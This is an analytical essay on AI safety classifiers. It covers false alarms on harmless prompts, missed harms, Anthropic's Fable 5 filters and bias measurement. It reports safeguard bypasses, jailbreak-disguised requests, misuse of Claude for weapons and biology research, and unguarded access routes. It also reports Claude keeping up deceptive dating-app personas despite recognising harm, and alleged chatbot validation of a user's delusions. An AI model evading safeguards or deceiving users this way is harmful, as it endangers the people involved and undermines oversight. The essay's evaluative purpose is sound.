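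Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording. They used only the prompts that PHTest's annotators had marked as harmless, leaving out the controversial ones. WildGuard classified 77% of these prompts correctly and flagged the other 23%. The table shows nine of the models, with their average F1 on six other test sets that mix harmful and harmless text.

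| Guard model | Harmless prompts flagged | Average F1 on mixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 2% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 5% | 78% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 7% | 76% |
| LLaDA-Guard, 8B | 12% | 85% |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 20% | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 20% | 83% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 23% | 85% |
| Granite Guardian, 5B | 27% | 82% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 72% | 70% |

ShieldGemma has a false-alarm rate of only 2%, but its low F1 suggests that this is because it seldom flags anything. LLaDA-Guard matches WildGuard's F1 with about half as many false alarms, so at least some of WildGuard's false alarms aren't necessary for catching harm.

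WildGuard also had the highest F1 of all 13 models on XSTest's prompts, at 94.6%, but it didn't do as well on another set of tricky prompts. Its developers knew XSTest well because they had built a companion set of replies for it, and they may have trained the model on similar prompts.

Classifiers can flag harmless text more often when it contains more suspicious words. In the same paper, Lek and colleagues tested classifiers on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. Granite Guardian flagged 2% of the prompts with one such word and 11% of those with three. WildGuard's false alarms rose from one to three among about 113 prompts, which could easily be chance.

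A classifier can flag a safe reply because of the prompt that came before it. Researchers attached each of 250 safe replies first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. These classifiers may therefore block a chatbot's good answer to a dangerous question. ShieldGemma's verdicts didn't change. It uses separate instructions for judging prompts and replies, so this error seems fairly easy to avoid.

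Unusual formatting can also trigger a classifier. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used jailbreak techniques to disguise harmful requests from specialist fields. Some guard models, including Llama Guard 3, caught more of the disguised requests than of the originals. The researchers suspect that these models had missed the harm in the original requests and were reacting to traces of the disguise. If so, the models would probably also flag harmless text with the same formatting.

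### Identity, dialect and language

Classifiers can also flag harmless text because it mentions a group of people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Google studied a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements containing words such as "gay", which were much more common in the toxic comments than in the rest, partly because people used them as insults. The team tested the classifier on template sentences in which only the identity word changed, then reduced the problem by adding harmless text containing those words to the training data.

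*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Sap, Card and colleagues, found a problem that extra text of this kind would not fix. In widely used tweet datasets, annotators had marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, and classifiers trained on those labels reproduced the pattern. When the researchers told annotators about a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race, they were less likely to call it offensive, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

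The difference matters for testing as well as repair. In the Wikipedia case, the labels could be correct even though the mix of examples was misleading, so testing the classifier on correctly labelled harmless sentences exposes the error. If annotators misread a dialect, and people who misread it in the same way label the test set, a classifier that copies their mistakes will look accurate. To catch this, someone who speaks the dialect has to check the labels.

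It is uncertain whether current guard models still have these gaps. Lek and colleagues report a single false-alarm figure for all of PHTest, and Choi and colleagues report F1 by professional field, so neither study compares groups of speakers. Several guard models from 2024 and 2025 still react to words regardless of meaning, so the underlying weakness persists. But a model could have learned to handle "gay" correctly and still misclassify harmless uses of "kill", particularly if its developers trained it on the first problem because it was well known.

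A proper comparison also needs about 2,300 harmless texts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. The result can depend on how the tester measures the gap. If the rates for two dialects fall from 20% and 10% to 2% and 1%, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one, but the classifier still flags harmless text in the first dialect twice as often. Such gaps also distort any comparison of groups based on flag counts.

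A classifier trained mostly on English can both flag harmless text and miss harmful text in other languages. It may treat "negro", the ordinary Spanish word for the colour black, as an insult, and it may fail to recognise a Spanish threat. A low false-alarm rate in Spanish is therefore useful only if the classifier also catches harmful Spanish text. Translating an English test set would allow a first comparison, but it would leave out idioms and insults that exist only in Spanish. ExpGuard's data are entirely in English, and Choi and colleagues list other languages as future work.

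### Specialist fields

Professional vocabulary can lead a classifier to flag harmless text or miss harmful text. A pharmacist who asks about lethal doses or a programmer who wants to kill a child process is using standard terms that sound violent. Choi and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem, a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request is for help with misrepresentation, but a general-purpose guard model may not flag it.

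Choi and colleagues built ExpGuard, a guard model for finance, medicine and law, along with a test of 2,275 items. They had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia, then made harmless prompts from Wikipedia articles on related subjects. ExpGuard reached an F1 of 93.3% on the test's prompts, compared with 84.4% for WildGuard and 71.1% for Llama Guard 3. Its lead over WildGuard was wider on replies about medicine, at 86.2% to 62.8%.

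The main results give only F1, which doesn't separate false alarms from misses. If a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and a classifier catches every harmful one, its false-alarm rate is

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = 2\left(\frac{1}{F_1} - 1\right),$$

which is 37% for an F1 of 84.4%. A classifier with no false alarms and a miss rate of 27% would have the same F1. WildGuard could be anywhere between these extremes. For ExpGuard, the corresponding limits are 14% false alarms and 13% misses. A hospital that wants to know how often a guard model would interrupt its doctors can't find out from these scores.

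Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labeled harmful asks for a reliable procedure for arbitrage betting, which is backing every outcome with different bookmakers to lock in a profit. According to the accompanying explanation, this isn't always illegal, though many betting sites forbid it. If a guard model flags the question, the test scores the flag as correct, but the person asking might reasonably call it a false alarm. Three language models chose the initial labels. Several of the paper's authors with banking experience then checked the financial ones, and agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts. But they could see the existing labels while revising them, which tends to increase agreement, and no doctors or lawyers checked the labels in the other two fields.

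ExpGuard's advantage depends heavily on specialist training data made in the same way as the test. Without that data, its F1 on prompts fell to 85.3%, barely above WildGuard's. The advantage may come from real knowledge of the fields, but it may also come partly from familiarity with GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o wrote the harmful prompts from instructions about risk, while the harmless ones started out as encyclopaedia articles. Testing on questions from working professionals would settle this better than testing on more synthetic ones.

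### The Fable 5 filters

Anthropic accepted many false alarms from its new classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) explains that it put the classifiers' robustness and coverage ahead of their precision. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and the development of advanced language models. In the chat apps, a flagged biology or cybersecurity request went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. When developers called Fable 5 from their own programs, Anthropic blocked flagged requests unless the developers had arranged a substitute model.

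At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes flags on dangerous requests and counts sessions instead of messages, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also averages over people with very different jobs. If 3% of sessions were about biology and nearly all of them triggered the classifiers, biology would add only about three percentage points to the average, but a biologist would hardly ever get an answer from Fable 5.

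Users began complaining almost at once. A journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the older model, though the question worked by the time the article appeared. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who complained that the word "cancer" alone triggered a biosecurity flag. Other users filed reports about a CV for a security job and laboratory management software. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. Several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused or rerouted some of their test prompts, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

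These cases are different kinds of false alarm. Anthropic had said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8, so a classifier that flagged "What is protein?" was roughly following its rules. It was in effect labeling the question by topic, and the rules were too broad. The rerouting of Lee's work looks more like a classifier error. After putting Fable 5 back into service in July, Anthropic published a list of benign uses that it doesn't intend to block. The list includes log analysis and incident response, and Anthropic describes any blocks on the listed uses as likely false positives. More training examples could correct this kind of error, but fixing the protein case also required new rules.

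The filter on language model development caused a separate dispute because it originally lowered the quality of answers without telling the user. Anthropic apologised within days and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it argued that hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false alarms, while visible ones have to be more robust because people can probe them. Someone who sees each block can keep rewording a request until it passes, so a visible filter has to block a wider range of requests. An Anthropic spokesperson warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined the filters. But users can't report false alarms they don't notice, so outsiders had no good way to check whether the hidden safeguards had caused "very few".

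### A wider margin in June, a narrower one in August

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards. The method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed no special capability, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested could write the same demonstration.

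Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how much more often. By Anthropic's own account, programmers got more false alarms so that it could close a gap that had given attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The change did help to get the model back into service.

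In August, Anthropic revised its biology classifier to interrupt fewer harmless requests. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It expected far fewer interruptions for people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. A question about how much paracetamol is dangerous is both an everyday health question and a toxicology question, so it is hard to predict how it would be classified under the new rules.

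Anthropic measured an 85% fall in biology-related switches, but we can't tell from that figure what share of the remaining flags are mistakes. Suppose 95 of every 100 switches at launch involved harmless requests, and the 85 that disappeared were all among them. Ten of the remaining 15 switches, or two-thirds, would still be false alarms.

### When a high false-alarm rate is defensible

Anthropic's main argument for a broad filter is that the worst misses could be catastrophic, and that dangerous biology often looks like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can present their work as similar research. The safety margin this filter creates also helps against jailbreaks, since a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may reach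 only harmless material.

A simple calculation supports this kind of caution. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, and let $\lambda$ again be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Flagging the request has an expected cost of $1-p$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\lambda$, so the company should flag it when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a miss is as bad as 99 wrong blocks, the company should flag any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it reroutes flagged requests instead of blocking them, and a wrong reroute is a tenth as bad as a wrong block, then a miss is as bad as 990 wrong reroutes and the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Nearly all requests just above that threshold are harmless, but flagging them is still the right decision.

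But this argument doesn't justify flagging "What is protein?". The harm from a miss depends on what the answer would let somebody do, and school biology textbooks already answer this question. Using a single large $\lambda$ for all of biology treats it like a question about altering a virus. The better defence of the launch filter is that Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably separate harmless biology questions from dangerous ones, and waiting for one would have delayed the model for everyone. Biologists who used the chat apps still had Opus 4.8, so the filter left them no worse off than a delay would have. This defence justifies a temporary filter, and it weakens as better classifiers become available.

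The calculation also doesn't account for how false alarms are distributed among users. Suppose 2% of a million harmless messages contain alarming words, and a classifier flags 23% of those, as WildGuard did on PHTest, but only 0.1% of the rest. It produces 4,600 false alarms among the 20,000 messages with alarming words and 980 among the other 980,000. The overall false-alarm rate is under 0.6%, but 82% of the false alarms come from 2% of the messages. If those messages come mainly from nurses, crime writers and security staff, these people will find the product unreliable while the average user sees little wrong with it.

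Exemptions can spare some legitimate users from being blocked. Anthropic now has a verification programme that gives life science professionals more permissive filters. It plans to keep blocking penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, until it can better limit access to people it trusts. Verification makes sense here because the text of a request can't prove who is asking or with what authority. It helps students, patients and hobbyists much less, since they may have no employer to vouch for them.

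False alarms caused by dialect or identity are much harder to defend than false alarms on biology questions. A question about viruses is at least slightly more likely than a question about cooking to come from someone planning a biological attack, so a broad biology filter gives some protection. Flagging people because they write in African American English or mention that they are gay doesn't protect anyone, since neither is evidence of harm. Correcting these errors wouldn't require letting any more harmful requests through, so a high value of $\lambda$ can't justify them.

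## Harmful conversations that pass unflagged

Some harmful conversations pass because the classifier mislabels them, even though the policy covers them and the classifier has the full text. Better training can reduce these errors, but it does little for conversations that pass for other reasons. The policy may have no category for the harm, or the harmful message may contain only ordinary words. The harm may build up over many messages that would each be acceptable alone, or it may depend on a fact that appears nowhere in the text. Some conversations never reach a classifier. People who deliberately disguise harmful requests also cause misses, but they are far from the only cause.

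### Sixty-eight chatbot failures

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many real chatbot failures existing moderation systems would have caught. The team, at Giskard AI, reviewed over 700 reported incidents and kept 68 for which they found good evidence and enough of the conversation. In one, from 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was asked whether the Holocaust happened and replied that "it was made up". The team also made a corrected version of each failure, with the same user messages but harmless replies, which GPT-4o drafted and people edited.

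The team ran both sets through ten moderation systems. For comparison, they also gave both sets to three general-purpose language models, along with a list of ten kinds of failure they had compiled from the incidents. Those models are in the last three rows of the table.

| System | Failures flagged (of 68) | Corrected versions flagged (of 68) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 | 51% |
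| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 | 12% |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 | 1% |
| Llama Guard with an injection filter | 29 | 12 | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 | 4% |
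| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 2 | 3% |

The false-alarm rates here differ from the paper's "FPR" column, which gives the share of flags that are wrong. For LLM Guard, 35 of 87 flags were wrong, or 40%.

The test is also somewhat generous to systems that can't take in a whole conversation. For the original failures, the team checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages and counted a flag on either as a catch. For the corrected versions, they checked only the chatbot's messages, because some of the users had written something objectionable. A system could therefore get credit for flagging the user's question while missing the harmful reply, and the same question couldn't count against it in the corrected version.

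OpenAI's tool and Perspective still caught very little, mainly because their policies cover other kinds of content. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which neither tool is meant to detect. Le Jeune and colleagues also define harm from the point of view of the company running the chatbot, and in almost 90% of the incidents the main damage was to that company's reputation. For example, they count a chatbot's sarcasm about the company as a failure, although it is safe under OpenAI's policy.

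GPT-4o was much more capable than most of the other models, could process the whole conversation, and used a list of categories drawn from the incidents in the test. The study can't separate the effects of these three advantages. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected replies, which might have made it less likely to flag them, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't used to draft them and flagged even fewer. Several of the incidents were international news, so they may also have been in the models' training data.

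With 68 conversations, the 95% interval for OpenAI's recall runs from about 6% to 22%, and GPT-4o's from about 80% to 95%. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but it could easily explain the order of the systems in the middle of the table. A system with no false alarms in 68 conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against treating the set as a quantitative benchmark. The results describe the versions of the tools available in April 2025.

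Collections of public failures also have a selection effect, because a conversation that a filter stops rarely becomes a news story. They consist largely of cases that got past whatever protection the company had, so a filter's recall on them probably understates its recall on all harmful conversations. Such collections are more useful for finding out why things go wrong. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 9% to other technical faults and 15% to intentional abuse, so in most of them nobody was trying to get around a filter.

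### Harms without a category

One category in RealHarm covers chatbots that disrupt the business that deploys them, for example by promising customers free products. A message offering a customer a free sofa contains no hate, violence or sex, so a general-purpose moderation tool is unlikely to flag it. The business has to write its own rule against such offers. The results for GPT-4o and Claude suggest that a capable model can enforce such a rule fairly well.

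A company can also ban a use without having a classifier that enforces the ban properly. Anthropic's usage policy bans weapons design, yet *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several groups that used Claude to write software for weapons. A cell in northern Yemen worked on guidance software for rockets and missiles and test-fired one rocket, apparently without success. The existing safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all of them. Anthropic has since introduced new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. Companies typically add a category like this after they discover the gap by investigating a case.

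### Ordinary words

The operator of Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, took it offline in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight. Magazines regularly print the same kind of advice, so a classifier that checked only Tessa's wording would have had to flag many ordinary dieting tips to catch it. Giving the classifier a one-line description of the chatbot's users would have made the problem much easier to detect.

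Delusions raise a similar difficulty. The estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself is suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges the chatbot told him he wasn't crazy and that enemies, including people he knew, were trying to assassinate him. "You're not crazy" comforts most people, but it confirms the belief of a man who thinks somebody has implanted computer chips in his brain. The alleged remark about assassins is alarming in any conversation, but it is neither a threat nor a call to violence, so it may fall outside rules written for those. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that a related case in a state court didn't justify dismissing the suit, but he didn't decide whether the allegations are true.

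### Harm spread over many messages

Weak evidence can add up over a conversation. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a certain kind of message is twice as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. After one such message, the odds of harm are 2 to 999, or about 0.2%, and hardly any company would act on that. After ten of them, if each is independent evidence, the odds are

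$$\frac{1}{999} \times 2^{10} \approx 1.03,$$

or slightly better than even. A classifier that judges messages one at a time can't tell this conversation from thousands of harmless ones, however well it judges each message. A classifier that combines all ten could send the conversation to a reviewer. In practice the odds would rise more slowly, because messages in the same conversation often repeat the same clue.

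Five of the ten moderation systems in RealHarm classified single messages, and the other five classified the last message or the last exchange, so none classified a conversation as a whole.

Even a classifier that covers a full conversation misses harm spread across separate conversations over several weeks. One user in Anthropic's report, a self-described procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow, had Claude look up suppliers, draft requests for price quotes and write tender documents. The goods included magnetometers and oxygen systems for aircrews, and Anthropic believes the buyers were probably Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic says this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

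That explains only part of the case, because the same user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A classifier with a rule about sanctions evasion could have flagged those briefings. Anthropic combines each customer's flags every night, which helps with scattered activity, but only if the classifier flags at least a few of the messages.

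### Facts outside the text

When a user asked BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, "Who is a terrorist?", it named a Dutch politician who had served in the European Parliament. The same sentence could have been true with another name. A content classifier can't tell from the wording whether such a statement is true, and false statements in general escape classifiers for this reason.

The missing fact can also be about the product. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and had Claude play most of the people on them. Anthropic counted over 4,700 such personas in two weeks of April 2026, talking to at least 25,000 people. Users paid for the conversations with coins bought in the app. A message about a lovely day at the beach is harmless in a role-play app whose users know they are talking to a model, but on these apps the same message helped take money from people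 who thought they had met someone. Anthropic says the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app.

The one clue in those instructions was a requirement that the personas never reveal they were automated and that they deflect requests for photos or video calls. Some legitimate role-play apps presumably have a similar requirement, so a classifier that blocked on this alone would produce many false alarms. But it would have been a good reason for someone to check how the studio advertised its apps.

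### Biology research that looked legitimate

The same report from Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could serve medicine or weapons. The people involved were working scientists who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and each request could have come from an ordinary laboratory.

| Research | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|
| Grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests |
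| Planning experiments on bird flu's adaptation to mammals | Let the work through on two weak, older models |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let it through on Opus 5 |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Let most of it through, by design |
| Computer redesign of several toxins | Let most of it through, by design |

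The classifier flagged the chikungunya application, and the flag led Anthropic to investigate and ban the accounts it could link to the request. After the block, Claude still gave editorial help with other documents from the same project.

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all of them on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. According to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, Anthropic said it guarded its older models less strictly because tests had shown that they were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biology. Their safeguards were therefore aimed mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic judges that the researcher got mainly clerical help and some assistance with study design. If that is right, the loose classifier allowed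 limited damage, and the strict classifiers on better models did some good by restricting the researcher to weaker ones. But this is Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody outside the company can check it against the conversations.

In the more awkward orthopoxvirus case, the applicant wanted to find the viral genes that shut down one of the body's defences, and to confirm that removing such a gene weakens the virus in mice. Opus 5, a far more capable model, drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the dosing. According to Anthropic, the classifiers allowed this because the research was dual-use and explicitly about weakening the virus, but the knowledge is just as useful to somebody who wants to preserve or strengthen the same function. The label seems to have depended on the stated purpose, although a different purpose would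 not have changed the information. The mosquito question shows roughly the reverse problem, since one alarming word can get a harmless request flagged.

In the two toxin cases, the classifier followed its rules. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds, mostly for stated medical purposes. A broader rule would block some useful medical research, because the same toxin can be both a weapon and a medicine. Several countries once pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use it against migraine.

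It is unclear how many of the four cases that passed were misses. Anthropic says it does not claim the scientists intended harm. It banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from an unsupported region, not for anything related to biology. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. According to WDBO, Anthropic said it blocked each malicious activity it identified. For the toxin research, that can only mean it closed the accounts after the work had gone on largely unhindered.

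Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably infer a user's intent in such technical fields, so it can't allow the beneficial work while blocking the harmful work. The company wants to offer advanced biology only to verified users, and to keep enough data to investigate suspicious accounts. Its argument is convincing for the toxins, where well-intentioned and malicious researchers could send identical requests. It is less convincing for the orthopoxvirus application, which described high-containment facilities and planned work with live viruses. A stricter rule could have sent that text to a human reviewer without requiring the classifier to infer intent. Someone would still have to choose that rule, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies now make such value judgements without democratic oversight.

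These are also only the cases that Anthropic found and chose to publish. They show several ways dangerous research can pass unflagged, but not how often it does. The same limitation applies to Anthropic's statement that its classifiers robustly guard the areas they were designed for, because the report would not include a successful request that nobody noticed.

### Conversations no classifier checked

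Anthropic uses contractors hired by other companies to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers didn't run on any of this traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes the details from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The companies that hired them did the vetting, and many had no screening that could have stopped even someone trying to make a known biological weapon.

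A software setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. This made the gap worse than an ordinary miss, because when a classifier misses a conversation, the text is usually still in the logs, where a later review can find it. Here no review process received the conversations, so finding a harmful one meant going back to the raw transcripts.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that the contractors and its own staff had sent through the platforms in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

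- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- About 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get harmful answers on purpose so that the company can fix the weaknesses.
- 62 came from other work.

Staff read every conversation in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

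This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the rest. Anthropic's report concedes that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of the hiring companies, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Their conversations would then be among the red-teaming transcripts, where a request for dangerous biology looks like part of the job. Staff read only about one in 13 of those transcripts. They found no concerning cases, but by the rule of thumb for such samples, up to a tenth of the red-teaming transcripts could still have been concerning.

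The scan is also a classifier and has its own miss rate. It covered only users' messages, so it could have missed a bland question that got a dangerous answer. Reading flagged transcripts can't reveal such misses, and a random sample of unflagged ones would probably contain none of the few that matter.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk as very low, but it now says the rating should have been low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this correction applies to the category of chemical and biological weapons that already exist. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain unknown to it. An outside tip in April 2026 had already alerted it to a similar problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to other models. This access had been open for several weeks,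 and for about two of them it included the powerful Mythos Preview, which was running without any blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic closed off the access the day it learned of it.

A published recall figure doesn't account for such gaps, but harmful conversations that never reach the classifier lower the whole system's recall, just as the first stage's misses do in a cascade. The bigger worry is that people who want dangerous help may look for the unguarded route. A company can easily test for these gaps by sending a harmful test message through every route into its models and checking whether the classifier responds. Such a test on the contractor platforms would very probably have exposed the gap within a day. It can't cover models that run elsewhere, and anyone whose request Claude blocks can take it to another company's chatbot or to an open model with no classifier attached.

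### Flags that nobody acted on

A conversation can also end in harm after the classifier has flagged it. The company may only have logged the flag, or the queue for human review may have been too long. Outsiders can't tell this apart from a miss, but a better classifier wouldn't fix it.

In the earlier example of a million conversations, the classifier raises 10,790 flags, of which 800 are right, and misses 200 harmful conversations. If the company relies on human review and its staff can read 1,000 of the flagged conversations, chosen at random, they will find about 74 harmful ones. The other 726 harmful conversations that were flagged get no response, so the classifier had flagged nearly four-fifths of the harmful conversations that nobody dealt with.

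Raising recall from 80% to 90% at the same false-alarm rate would only increase the number of harmful conversations the staff find from about 74 to 83. They would find many more by reading the highest-scoring conversations first.

In a related example from the dating apps, Claude recognised the harm during its reasoning in a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude still replied in character, although the harm was clear enough from the text.

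The difference is central to Raine v. OpenAI, which the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed in a San Francisco court in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged many of their son's messages for self-harm, but the company let the conversations continue. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and said in its reply to the complaint that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. If the parents' account of the flags is right, the classifier worked as intended on those messages, and the failure was in the process the company had set up for responding to flags.

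Other complaints leave open whether a classifier flagged the conversation. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit by parents who say that 23 days before he died, their son asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. The suit accuses OpenAI of failing to intervene although it had the technical ability to flag dangerous conversations, but that ability doesn't establish that a classifier flagged this one. The classifier may have missed the message, scored it just below the threshold, or flagged it and triggered only a helpline number.

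Companies have legal reasons to care whether a classifier missed a conversation or its flag was ignored. In a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A flag in the company's records would make it harder to argue that it couldn't have known, though flagging a conversation for violence is far from knowing about a plan. A flag also wouldn't settle whether the company had a duty to warn. To tell a miss from an ignored flag, a court or an outside investigator needs the classifier's scores, the threshold at the time, and a record of what the software and the staff did after each flag.

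## Whether content labels can measure bias

People who call a chatbot biased may mean that it insults a group, treats similar people differently, or favours one side in politics. A chatbot can have one of these faults without the others.

A harm label on a single response can record hostile language about a group. "Women are too stupid to vote" is an insult whoever asked for it. Unequal treatment is detectable only by comparing responses. If a chatbot helps Greg and turns away Jamal, who asked for the same thing, no label on either reply alone can detect the bias. Political slant is partly detectable in a single reply, such as one in which the chatbot states its own opinion on abortion or leaves out one side of the debate. But if the chatbot writes a campaign speech for one party and declines to write one for the other, the slant is detectable only by comparing the two replies.

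### The argument from flag rates

A company that already runs a classifier can count its flags by group at almost no cost. The case for treating the result as a measure of bias goes like this:

1. Biased output contains language that the classifier flags.
2. The classifier makes errors at the same rates for every group.
3. So if it flags output for one group more often than for another, the chatbot behaves differently towards the two groups.

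Researchers often use scores in a similar way. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports a "bias gap", such as

$$\Delta_{\text{gender}} = p_{\text{male}} - p_{\text{female}},$$

for three kinds of score: toxicity from the open classifier Detoxify, sentiment from a tool based on word lists, and regard, which rates the attitude a text expresses towards a group.

### Bias in inoffensive words

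The first premise is false for much stereotyping. In *TriEval* (2026), Llama 3 and Mistral described male chief executives as confident and decisive, and female ones as empathetic and collaborative. The language model judging the answers found no bias because the descriptions were equally positive and professional.

Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, tested the premise on 450,000 texts. They had 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, continue openings such as "Women can" and "Why are women so", along with matching openings about men and about people in general. People then read a sample of the texts that a sexism classifier had flagged and Detoxify had rated as clean, without knowing which model wrote them or how they had scored. These readers judged 77% of the GPT-2 texts and 69% of the GPT-3 texts demeaning or stereotyping, so Detoxify had missed a lot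 of real sexism. The figure was 0% for GPT-4 and 8% for GPT-5, so the sexism classifier had usually been wrong to flag those texts. The sample contained only 62 such texts, but the difference between the older and newer models is too large to be due to chance.

The paper's main claim is that bias in the later models shifted to a form that neither classifier could detect. When GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, 7% of its continuations about men named breast cancer, and none of those about women did. Toxicity classifiers and the human readers both rated these texts as harmless. Wyer and colleagues argue that the harm is in the uneven distribution. They found a difference that no toxicity score would reveal, but showing that it is discrimination takes a further argument. Almost everyone knows that women can get breast cancer, but many people are surprised that men can, which makes it a natural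 way to continue "Men can".

Regard scores are also hard to interpret. The gap in regard between women and men tended to be larger in later models, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between its size and release date, while the Detoxify gap showed no trend. But the gap was reversed in the GPT-4 models, whose texts about women were less negative than their texts about men. Wyer and colleagues call this over-correction, but someone else might call it progress for women or a new bias against men. We can't tell which reading is right from the size of the gap.

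### When errors differ between groups

The second premise matters most when harmful output is rare. For any group, the flag rate is

$$f = \pi r + (1-\pi)a,$$

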